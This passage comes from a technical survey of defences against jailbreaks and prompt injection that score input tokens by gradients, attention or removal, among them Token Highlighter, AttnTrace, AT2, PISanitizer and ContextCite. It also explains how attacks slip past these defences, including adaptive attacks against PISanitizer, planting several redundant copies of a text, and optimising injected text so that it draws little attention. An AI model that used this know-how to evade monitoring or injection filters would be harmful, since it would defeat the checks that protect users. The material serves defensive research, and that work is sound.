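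Weakening random tokens lowered average success by 0.180, and choosing the tokens by gradient lowered it by another 0.408. In this comparison, about 31% of the protection comes from weakening any tokens at all and 69% from choosing them by gradient.

Random weakening's share of the reduction varies a lot between attacks. It was more than half for GCG and Manyshot, which both used machine-optimised strings in this experiment. Such strings tend to break when anything in them changes. The share was under a fifth for AutoDAN and AIM, where the gradients made a large difference. Random weakening had no clear benefit against PAIR, where the change of 0.02 amounts to two prompts out of 100.

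The results differed on LLaMA-2, which resisted most of the attacks without a defense, with an average attack success rate of 0.115. Random weakening reduced the rate to 0.030 and Token Highlighter reduced it to 0.018, so random weakening achieved nearly nine-tenths of Token Highlighter's reduction without any attribution. However, the rate was low to begin with, and almost all of the reduction came from GCG attacks.

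Even the 69% on Vicuna flatters the gradients somewhat, because shrinking high-gradient tokens also did more damage to ordinary answers. A fairer comparison would hold usefulness constant. The appendix includes gentler settings that make this roughly possible:

- Multiplying the top quarter of tokens by 0.4 gave a win rate of 0.751 and attack success of 0.463.
- Multiplying the top half by 0.4 gave a win rate of 0.733 and attack success of 0.335.

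The random control had a win rate of 0.743 and attack success of 0.550. At about the same usefulness, choosing tokens by gradient lowered attack success by between 0.09 and 0.22. That advantage is real but much smaller than the full gap of 0.408. The rest of the gap came with a loss of usefulness that the random control didn't have.

In the same settings, the defence was sensitive to the strength of the edit. With a quarter of the tokens selected, average success was 0.142 at $\beta = 0.3$, 0.463 at 0.4 and 0.597 at 0.5. For AIM, it rose from 0.05 to 0.85 as $\beta$ increased from 0.3 to 0.4. The attribution scores were the same each time, so a correct ranking provides little protection if the edit is too weak.

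Hu and colleagues found that, in harmless prompts, the method selects words and punctuation marks that make a sentence a question or a command, such as "How", "Please", the question mark and the full stop. It did the same for harmful requests with no jailbreak around them. In their GCG examples, by contrast, all the selected tokens were inside the added string.

A token's high rank therefore doesn't show that the prompt is malicious. Token Highlighter has no threshold for leaving a prompt unchanged, so it weakens a quarter of the tokens in every message, even a question about making apple juice. The model can still answer most ordinary questions, perhaps because it can understand a question like this one when its question mark is weakened. A defender who used the same ranking to block prompts or accuse users of attacks would need another test.

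### Newer models

Vicuna-7B-V1.5 and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat date from 2023 and are far smaller and weaker than the models people use in 2026. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), by the same team, tests Token Highlighter on somewhat newer models. Among jailbreaks that had succeeded against each undefended model, the share that still worked with the defence was 0.25 for Gemma2-9B, 0.28 for Llama3.1-8B, 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. The average win rate fell only slightly, from 83.15% to 82.91%.

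The tests differ, so these results are not directly comparable with 0.142, though they look much worse. Every prompt here had already worked once, so attack success started at 1.00. The researchers also set $\beta$ to 0.5 for all four models to bring attack success close to that of a rival defence they were proposing. A stronger edit might have stopped more attacks but harmed more answers. Some of the improvement may be luck, though, because a model that samples its responses may refuse a prompt that had worked the first time. Without a random-token control, we also can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the gradients.

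*Attention Slipping* also offers a possible reason why weakening the wrong tokens can help. During a successful jailbreak, the models' attention to the harmful request fell, and stronger soft removal restored some of it. If the surrounding text draws attention away from the request, weakening almost any of that text could have some effect.

The best evidence from more recent models concerns a different task. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gradient norm to detect planted documents in a retrieval system. Its method, TRACE, starts with the stock reply "Yes, the answer is:" as the target and finds the five highest-scoring tokens in each retrieved document. It looks for words or phrases that recur across documents, then repeats the search with each one as the new target. If influential tokens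 still recur, it raises an alarm.

In tests that included Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Phi-4-mini, TRACE at a balanced setting caught 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. The gradient norm is therefore still informative in newer models. But TRACE depends heavily on the processing steps around the gradients. It discards punctuation before ranking, and when Chen and colleagues put the punctuation back, false alarms rose from 13% to 73%. This fits what Token Highlighter selects in harmless questions.

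TRACE also relies on several documents supporting the same answer, so it isn't designed to catch a single planted document. Agreement among clean documents can also trigger it. The false alarm rate was 39% on 17 sets of clean documents in which at least three supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE for initial screening but advise against using it alone to block anything.

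TRACE detects but doesn't edit, so it doesn't show whether shrinking embeddings would protect a current model. *SoK* (2026), a broad review of jailbreaks and defences, reports a comparison of sixteen defences on Llama-3.1-8B that doesn't include Token Highlighter. Soft removal appears to have no published test on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Why short prompts are easier

Token Highlighter can tolerate an inaccurate ranking because its prompts are short and it edits a large share of their tokens. In a 40-token prompt it shrinks ten tokens, and the attack may fail as long as those ten include a few of the important ones.

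An agent might instead read 40,000 tokens of email, including a 20-token sentence with an injected instruction. If 1% of the harmless tokens have larger gradients than the tokens in that sentence, that is about 400 tokens, twenty times as many as the sentence contains. In the short prompt, 1% would be less than one token. Shrinking the top quarter would catch the instruction, but it would also weaken 10,000 tokens, including many that the user needs.

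Gradients probably also become less reliable as inputs get longer. Long inputs often contain several passages that support the same output, which makes saturation more likely. Attention weights add up to one at each step, so a single token in a long input usually has a smaller share, and its effect is harder to distinguish from thousands of small, irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues avoid some of this by ranking tokens within each document instead of across all documents. They still warn that false alarms can rise as a system retrieves more documents, because words have more chances to recur by accident.

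Combining token scores into scores for longer spans should reduce the noise, but with gradients, developers must choose whether to measure the lengths before or after combining them, as well as whether to add or average. Averaging the lengths keeps every token's contribution, while averaging the vectors first lets gradients in opposite directions cancel. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration for developers, scores one jailbreak prompt on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both by word and by phrase. The highest-scoring word belongs to the string that the attacker added. When the demonstration scores phrases and combines the gradients differently, the phrase containing that word drops to third out of four, below the ordinary verb that opens the request. A defender would therefore edit different text depending on which average the software used.

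Scoring tokens by gradients also takes extra memory, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer, and these grow with the length of the input. Hu and colleagues estimate in *Attention Slipping* that Token Highlighter doubles the memory needed to run a model. That estimate includes gradients for all the model's weights, which scoring the prompt doesn't require, so a careful implementation should need less on a short prompt. On a very long prompt, the intermediate results alone could exceed the hardware's memory.

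## Scoring tokens by attention, including attention rollout

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so scoring tokens by attention needs no backward pass. It still requires access to the model's internals, and it can use a lot of memory because every layer produces weights for each pair of tokens. *AttnTrace* (Wang et al.) reports that plain attention scoring of a 30,000-token input took 74.8 GB of memory with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model.

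### What an attention weight measures

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how closely the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^{\top} k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights from one position sum to one. The head sends the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, to position $i$. In a model that generates text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

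A high attention weight shows that a head drew heavily on a token, but the output might have been the same without that token. The analyst also has to choose which weights to use. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens.

### An argument from 2019

Before transformers became standard, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention and presented them as the reason for a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks (which read a text word by word) with a single attention layer on top.

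"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out, which removes each word in turn and measures the effect. On film reviews from IMDB, attention's rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper then searched for different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

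*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objected that this search treated the weights as independent of the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had let every weight vary freely and had found a separate set of alternative weights for each text. A trained network might never produce those alternatives, in which case they are weak evidence about the weights it does produce.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the leave-one-out comparison, which reran the whole network on the shortened text. That comparison matters more to a defender, who also plans to remove words. Still, a weak correlation in recurrent networks doesn't settle how well attention scores tokens in transformers. Even in Jain and Wallace's tests, attention in simpler networks without recurrence had a correlation of about 0.65 with gradients on the same reviews.

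### Attention rollout

After a few transformer layers, the vector at each position contains information from many tokens, so a high attention weight on position 7 in layer 20 may have little to do with the seventh input token. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens.

Rollout first averages the heads in each layer, giving one matrix of weights $W_l$ for layer $l$. A transformer layer adds its result to the vector already at each position, so part of every vector passes through unchanged. Rollout represents this by averaging the weights with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the layers together:

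$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share of the final vector at position $i$. The multiplication sums over every path through the layers, much as CAGE sums over paths through generated sentences.

Consider three tokens and two layers, with these attention weights:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

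Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.05 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.35 & 0.1 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last token determines what the model writes next. Its row in $A_2$ says how to mix the rows of $A_1$:

$$0.35\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.1\,(0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.55\,(0.4, 0.05, 0.55) = (0.60,\ 0.0975,\ 0.3025)$$

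The first token gets 60% of the credit and the second gets less than 10%. With these weights, the first token ranks highest regardless of its content, even if it only marks the start of the text and the second token is the malicious one.

More layers make this worse. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always $(1, 0, 0)$ and any share that reaches it stays there. The other tokens pass some of their share to earlier positions at each layer. With 32 layers like the second one, the first token would receive more than 99.99% of the last token's rollout.

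Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on models in which every token can attend to every other, and they advise anyone applying it to a text generator to first correct for how many positions each token can attend to. Their main test used a small six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". The rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a pretrained model that classified film reviews, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that raw attention was the only established way of assigning relevance that Abnar and Zuidema compared with their methods.

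### Attention sinks

The first token would be a problem even without the multiplication, because large language models give it a lot of attention in individual layers. It is the best-known attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by this mismatch, since a token can also receive a lot of attention because it matters.

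Sinks probably form because a head's attention weights have to sum to one. When nothing in the earlier text is useful to the head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and the first token is visible from every position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) summarises the earlier research behind this explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so heavy attention to it adds very little to the head's output.

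For example, suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a start marker whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a malicious word whose value vector has length 2. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the word contributes one of length 0.2. The word therefore contributes 2.5 times as much as the marker, although its attention weight is only one eighth as large.

Removing the first token from the ranking doesn't solve the problem. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks later in the text too, at full stops, colons and line breaks, so a defender who deleted the highest-attention tokens could remove mostly punctuation. Some sinks may also be useful to the model. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that read images as well as text, cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input and affects the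 output.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout doesn't use value vectors, so it can't distinguish an attention sink from a token that supplies information. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position after attention mixes in information from other positions. A token that receives little attention could still cause a large change in those layers' output.

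Averaging the heads hides the differences between them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that disabled single heads in three models and measured accuracy on a general knowledge test. In the deeper layers, disabling heads that mostly attended to the first token tended to affect accuracy less than disabling other heads. Rollout gives those heads the same weight as the more useful ones, which adds to the first token's score.

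Rollout also has no target in the usual sense, so the last token's scores are the same whether the model then refuses or agrees. Like gradient norms, the scores have no sign. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of how the model's vectors change.

No published study appears to have used attention rollout to choose a safety intervention in a language model, which is unsurprising given rollout's bias towards the first token. The attention-based methods tested against attacks use the direct attention weights from output tokens to input tokens, without multiplying weights across layers.

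### Averaging only the tokens that matter

The simplest such method feeds the instruction, the context and the finished response through the model. It averages the attention from the response to each context token over all heads and layers, then averages these token scores within each passage. The scores are specific to that response, but they don't show whether a token made it more or less likely. Because the instruction comes before the context, the attention sink at the start of the prompt is not in any of the ranked passages.

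Wang and colleagues found that this average is too noisy. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops and other punctuation. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. If so, a sink inside a passage can be a useful sign that the model read the passage. AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most.

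Suppose a malicious passage has 100 tokens, of which five have a weight of 0.01 and the rest 0.0001, while every token in a harmless passage of the same length has a weight of 0.0008. Averaging the weights of all the tokens gives the malicious passage about 0.0006, so the harmless one ranks first. Averaging only the top five weights gives the malicious passage 0.01 and the harmless one 0.0008, so the malicious one ranks first. In the experiments, averaging the top five to ten weights worked best.

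### When several texts push the same output

When an attacker plants several texts that all call for the same answer, the texts split the attention, so each malicious token looks less important even though it is as dangerous as it would be alone. Suppose one malicious token has an exponentiated match of 9 with the query, and the total for all the other tokens is 1. The malicious token gets 90% of the attention. With two such tokens, each gets 9/19, or 47%, and with five, each gets just under 20%.

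Wang and colleagues call this attention dispersion. They prove an upper limit on the attention that a single head can give to any one of the context tokens that can induce the output. The limit depends on how many of these tokens there are and how much their keys differ. If the keys are identical, the limit is one divided by the number of tokens. If the keys differ greatly, the limit approaches 100% and rules out almost nothing.

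The proposition doesn't prove that more malicious texts always reduce the attention on each, because for a fixed difference between the keys, adding tokens lowers the limit at first but eventually raises it. Wang and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They replaced ordinary documents with poisoned ones while keeping the total length constant, and the highest weight on any poisoned token fell steadily, on average, as the number of poisoned documents rose.

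AttnTrace reduces the competition for attention among malicious passages by scoring random subsets of the passages. It selects 40% of them, scores them without the rest, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. If five of 50 passages are malicious, each malicious passage normally competes with four others. In a random subset that includes it, it competes with about 1.6 on average, so its score should rise. The shorter inputs also cut memory use by 47% in the 30,000-token case.

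AttnTrace seems to add avoidable noise when it averages, because it divides each passage's total by 30, the number of selections, instead of by the number that included the passage. A passage that happens to appear in 15 selections therefore scores 25% higher than one that appears in 12, when both draw the same attention each time.

Dispersion is a milder failure than the near-zero scores that leave-one-out gives when any one of several texts is enough to produce the output. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AttnTrace located planted texts more accurately than leave-one-out and usually more accurately than the much slower TracLLM. Wang and colleagues also tried to optimise malicious text to draw little attention while still producing the chosen output, but AttnTrace found it.

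When a defender can't inspect a model's weights, as with GPT-5, AttnTrace runs the same context and response through Llama-3.1-8B. The scores then measure Llama's attention to the text. This works when both models respond to the same planted passage, but it provides no direct evidence about what happened inside GPT-5.

### Learning which heads to trust

AttnTrace gives every head an equal say. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to trust each one. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of input $s$ as

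$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to $s$ while the model writes the response, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the coefficient for that head.

Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to a malicious sentence and 0.1 to a harmless one, while another gives 0.1 to the malicious sentence and 0.8 to the harmless one. Averaging the two heads equally ranks the harmless sentence first, by 0.45 to 0.35. Weighting the first head by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 ranks the malicious sentence first, by 0.55 to 0.17.

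AT2 learns the coefficients from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid about half the tokens at random, 32 times, and recorded the probability of the original response each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the sum of the visible tokens' scores tracked those probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

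The resulting scores predicted the effects of removing tokens better than averaged attention or gradients did, and about as well as methods that perform many removals for every new response. Coefficients learned from general-purpose examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task. Removing a token meant masking it so that the model could not attend to it, which is close to deletion but leaves the other tokens in their original positions.

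Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to improve answers. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again, which helped it on questions with many irrelevant passages. A defender trying to stop an attack would instead remove the highest-scoring passages. AT2 adds scores together, so it can't represent a case in which either of two texts is enough to produce the output.

Wang and colleagues found that AT2 did better than averaged attention on prompt injection attacks but worse on knowledge corruption attacks. They suggest that dispersion partly explains the worse result and that the most useful heads may differ between tasks. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that the attention on the tokens responsible for a successful jailbreak depends on where they are in the prompt.

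### Deleting text on the evidence of attention

AttnTrace and AT2 can be applied only once there is a response to explain. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention to clean a document before the main model reads it.

PISanitizer leaves out the user's request when it scores a document, because passages that answer the request would also draw attention and be deleted. It gives the document to a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B in the experiments, and tells that model to follow any instructions in the document. Attention should concentrate on an injected instruction if there is one, and no passage should stand out if the document contains no instructions. Geng and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because a more compelling instruction should draw more attention.

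The separate model generates a single token, and PISanitizer collects the attention from that token to every token in the document. It averages the heads within each layer and takes the highest layer average for each token, so that the other layers don't dilute a strong signal in one layer. It then smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks and merges those fewer than ten tokens apart into groups. If the group with the highest peak exceeds a threshold, PISanitizer deletes that group. It repeats the process up to five times in case the attacker planted several instructions.

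Each of these choices helped on a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The undefended model scored 0.59 on clean inputs, and so did the full method. Three variations did worse:

- Scoring with the user's request lowered the score on clean inputs to 0.42, because the defence deleted useful text.
- Averaging all the layers lowered it to 0.55.
- Judging each token separately forced a choice between deleting useful text and letting more attacks through. One threshold kept the clean score at 0.59 but let 16% of attacks succeed, compared with 1% for the full method.

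Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six kinds of long document task. An attack that combines several known tricks succeeded 27% to 97% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with PISanitizer. For GCG attacks, the success rate fell from 82–100% to at most 2%. Scores on clean documents didn't change, and PISanitizer deleted less than one token from them on average. In attacked documents, it removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of what it removed was injected text. The cleaning took about 1.8 seconds. It also protected larger models, and on a code-completion task it cut the success rate against GPT-5 from 68% to zero.

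These results depend on the document containing no instructions that the user needs. In AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, PISanitizer reduced attack success from 48% to 3%, but when there was no attack, it also lowered the share of tasks completed from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases where PISanitizer interfered, and in 11 of them it removed a legitimate instruction, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. High attention can show that a sentence works as an instruction, but not whether the user wants the agent to follow it.

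False information without an instruction is harder to handle, because the separate model has no instruction to follow. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later evaluation by a team that included several of the same researchers, found that PISanitizer reduced the success rate of knowledge corruption only from 81% to 67%.

The later evaluation also tested prompt injection on 13 datasets. Against PISanitizer, the combination of known tricks succeeded 4% of the time, in line with the earlier results, and a plain injected instruction succeeded 11% of the time. But an adaptive attack, which used feedback from the defence, succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 99% when there was no defence. In the original paper, none of six adaptive attacks had succeeded more than 4% of the time. On WASP, a test for agents that browse the web, PISanitizer made no real difference. Attacks succeeded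 37% of the time without it and 38% with it.

The attacker's dilemma is therefore much weaker than Geng and colleagues first argued. PISanitizer measures attention in one model under one instruction, but the cleaned text usually goes to a different model with a different instruction. An injected text can evidently control the second model without drawing unusual attention in the first.

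## Scoring parts of the input by removing them

Ablation methods remove or replace part of the input, run the model again and measure how the output changes. Gradients and attention weights, by contrast, come from running the model on the original input. Ablation methods need neither, only the probability of a chosen output, and some can work from the output's text alone. However, they require many extra runs of the model.

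All the methods below use $v(S)$, the probability that the model produces the chosen output when its context contains only the user's request and the texts in the set $S$. If $N$ is the set of all the texts, $v(N)$ is the probability with every text present and $v(\emptyset)$ is the probability with only the request. The methods differ in which sets they try and how they combine the results.

### Removing one text, or keeping only one

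Leave-one-out removes each text in turn and keeps all the others:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

CausalArmor scores tool results this way, using log-probabilities. The opposite approach, single-text contribution, gives the model each text with no others:

$$\text{STC}_i = v(\{i\})$$

Suppose two planted texts, A and B, each tell the model to give the same harmful output. The probability of that output is 0.95 with both texts, 0.93 with only A, 0.92 with only B and 0.02 with neither. Leave-one-out gives A a score of $0.95 - 0.92 = 0.03$ and B a score of $0.95 - 0.93 = 0.02$. Single-text contribution gives them 0.93 and 0.92.

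Now suppose A and B work only together, for example because one defines a phrase and the other contains an instruction to say it. The probability is 0.90 with both texts, 0.03 with only A, 0.04 with only B and 0.02 with neither. Leave-one-out gives 0.86 for A and 0.87 for B, while single-text contribution gives 0.03 and 0.04, barely more than the 0.02 with neither text.

Leave-one-out's scores for the redundant pair are correct, since deleting A alone lowers the probability by only 0.03. But it would be a mistake to conclude from them that A is harmless or that no deletion can stop the output, because deleting both texts would lower the probability to 0.02.

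Single-text contribution has the opposite flaw. In Wang and colleagues' test on prompt injections made of two texts that work only together, it found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to texts, the method adds them to an empty context one at a time and records how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. A text's score is its average increase over every possible order. For $n$ texts, this equals

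$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n - |R| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R) \big]$$

where $R$ is the set of texts already present and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those texts come before $i$.

Two texts can be added in only two orders. In the redundant pair, A raises the probability by $0.93 - 0.02 = 0.91$ if it comes first and by $0.95 - 0.92 = 0.03$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.47. The same calculation for B gives 0.46. In the pair that works only together, A adds 0.01 if it comes first and 0.86 if it comes second.

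| Score | Redundant A | Redundant B | Joint A | Joint B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-text contribution | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Shapley value | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.435 | 0.445 |

Shapley values are good for finding possible causes because they give both texts a substantial score in both cases. They also add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so they account for the whole effect.

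But Shapley values are a poor guide to what a deletion will do. Deleting A from the redundant pair would hardly change the probability, although its score of 0.47 suggests that the probability would roughly halve. Shapley values also barely distinguish the two cases, even though a defender has to delete both texts in the redundant pair and only one in the other. Leave-one-out and single-text contribution do distinguish them when used together, because a text that scores highly alone and near zero under leave-one-out must have a substitute, which may be another text or the model's own knowledge.

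### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of texts, usually sentences, and records the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a simple model that predicts this probability from which texts were present. Each text has an independent 50% chance of staying in each run.

Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros showing which texts are present. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a sum, so ContextCite first converts them to a scale with no limits:

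$$g(z) = \log \frac{v(z)}{1 - v(z)}$$

It then chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big( g(z_k) - b - w^{\top} z_k \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $m$ is the number of runs. The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score of text $j$. The last term, a penalty known as LASSO, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, even in a long context.

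That sparsity is also why ContextCite needs so few runs. If $k$ of $d$ texts matter, the number of runs grows roughly as $k \log d$, so doubling the length of a document adds only a few runs. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for an article of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

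The effects of redundant texts don't add up like this. Fitting the formula to all four combinations of the redundant pair, without the penalty, gives A a weight of 3.49 and B a weight of 3.35. Converted back to probabilities, the fitted model's predictions are 0.99 with both texts present and 0.72 with A deleted. The true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.92. The scores correctly mark both texts as important, but they greatly overstate the effect of deleting just one.

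More copies can also leave ContextCite with almost no evidence that the planted texts matter. If any one of five planted texts is enough to produce the output, a random removal stops it only when all five are absent, which has a probability of 1 in 32. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that this never happens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate information could break the linear model. They suggest leaving a few runs out of the fitting and checking whether the scores predict their results. This check is useful, but a handful of extra runs would probably also miss the rare case in which all five copies are absent. In their tests on prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

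### How often information is redundant

Redundancy is common in ordinary documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) looked for repeated facts in long documents with charts and tables. Of 154 questions from one standard test, 19.5% depended on a fact that also appeared somewhere the test's creators had not marked. The rate was higher for financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions in a larger sample depended on a repeated fact.

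They then covered the marked place and asked the question again. For facts with another copy in the input, 76% to 94% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. The share fell from 94% to 53% for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four models they tested, so the problem isn't limited to small models. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

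They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third of what it would as the only source, and the copies together scored about as much as a single source would. A defender who flags texts above a fixed score could therefore miss every copy.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Is this passage necessary for the answer? Removing the passage tests this.
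- Does the answer depend on this fact? Removing every copy of the fact tests this.
- Which copy did the model use? Removal can't settle this, because the answer survives the loss of either copy.

Someone investigating an attack may care about the last question, but a defender who only wants to stop the output can ignore it and delete every copy.

Finding the copies is harder. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the fact in the marked passage, search for other passages that might contain it and check each one. Covering everything this search found had 78% of the effect of covering every annotated copy. The AI model Claude made the annotations, and human reviewers checked them on a sample of questions. A simpler rule, covering any passage with the same key words or numbers, stopped at least as many answers but covered three times as much of the page. In whole documents, the search found only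 about 55% of the pages with copies. An attacker could make copies even harder to find by rewording each planted text.

The model's memory is another redundant source, and a defender can't delete it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removal scores identify the source of a claim when a model answers from retrieved documents. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, tested on one of them, scored 0.507. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from memory, so removing a passage lowers the claim's probability only slightly, whatever the source was.

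Running the model once with no context helps to check for this. In the examples above, $v(\emptyset)$ was 0.02, so the planted texts were clearly responsible. If it had been 0.80, the model would probably have given the same answer without them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods face the validity problem, since a shortened input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The usual complaint is that nobody can tell how much of the change in the prediction comes from the missing information and how much from the input being unfamiliar. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this complaint is too weak and that, for a particular trained model, the cause of the change is clear, because someone replaced the words and the prediction changed.

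They themselves object that the scores then depend on factors that shouldn't affect an explanation. For example, a model might be trained to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and compares the two predictions. But the training data for this task contained no mask tokens, so the model's prediction for one depends largely on the random numbers it started with and on the developers' settings. The word could therefore get different scores in two models that had learned the same things from the same data.

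Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the resulting input was more unusual for the model. Accuracy dropped least when they replaced tokens with a mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. Setting the tokens' embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token, and deleting the tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Both models were originally trained on text containing mask tokens, so the ranking might well differ for a current chat model.

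Their remedy is to train the model on inputs with random tokens missing. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much more robust to removal. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the most influential words that a random search could find lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but the retrained model's by only 32. Much of the 56-point drop seems to reflect how the ordinary model reacted to missing words rather than how important those words were.

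Researchers still disagree about how to handle this in language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace each removed token with a fixed one to keep the length stable. *Noiser* (2025) argues that even small substitutions can be too disruptive, and adds limited noise to the embeddings instead. That keeps the input closer to normal, but adding a little noise is a poor test of what happens when a whole sentence is removed.

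A cheaper approach is to correct the output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that missing information can push a model's predictions systematically towards one answer. In a medical example, hiding irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They correct the model's logits $z$ with a formula

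$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

and fit $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on the originals. This reduced the bias for scans, tables and medical questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction with a short list of possible answers. A model writing free text chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens, so a full matrix $W$ would have ten billion entries. They suggest simpler matrices when there are many possible answers. A more basic drawback for a defender is that the deployed model will run without the correction after the deletion, so the uncorrected probability better predicts what users will see.

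The methods also differ in how unusual their test inputs are. Removing one whole email leaves an ordinary input. ContextCite removes about half the sentences in each run, and Shapley values include runs with almost nothing left, so both sets of scores depend partly on how the model behaves in contexts that no defender intends to use.

Removing part of an input can change the meaning of what remains, even when the remaining text reads normally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, and the text falsely claims that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

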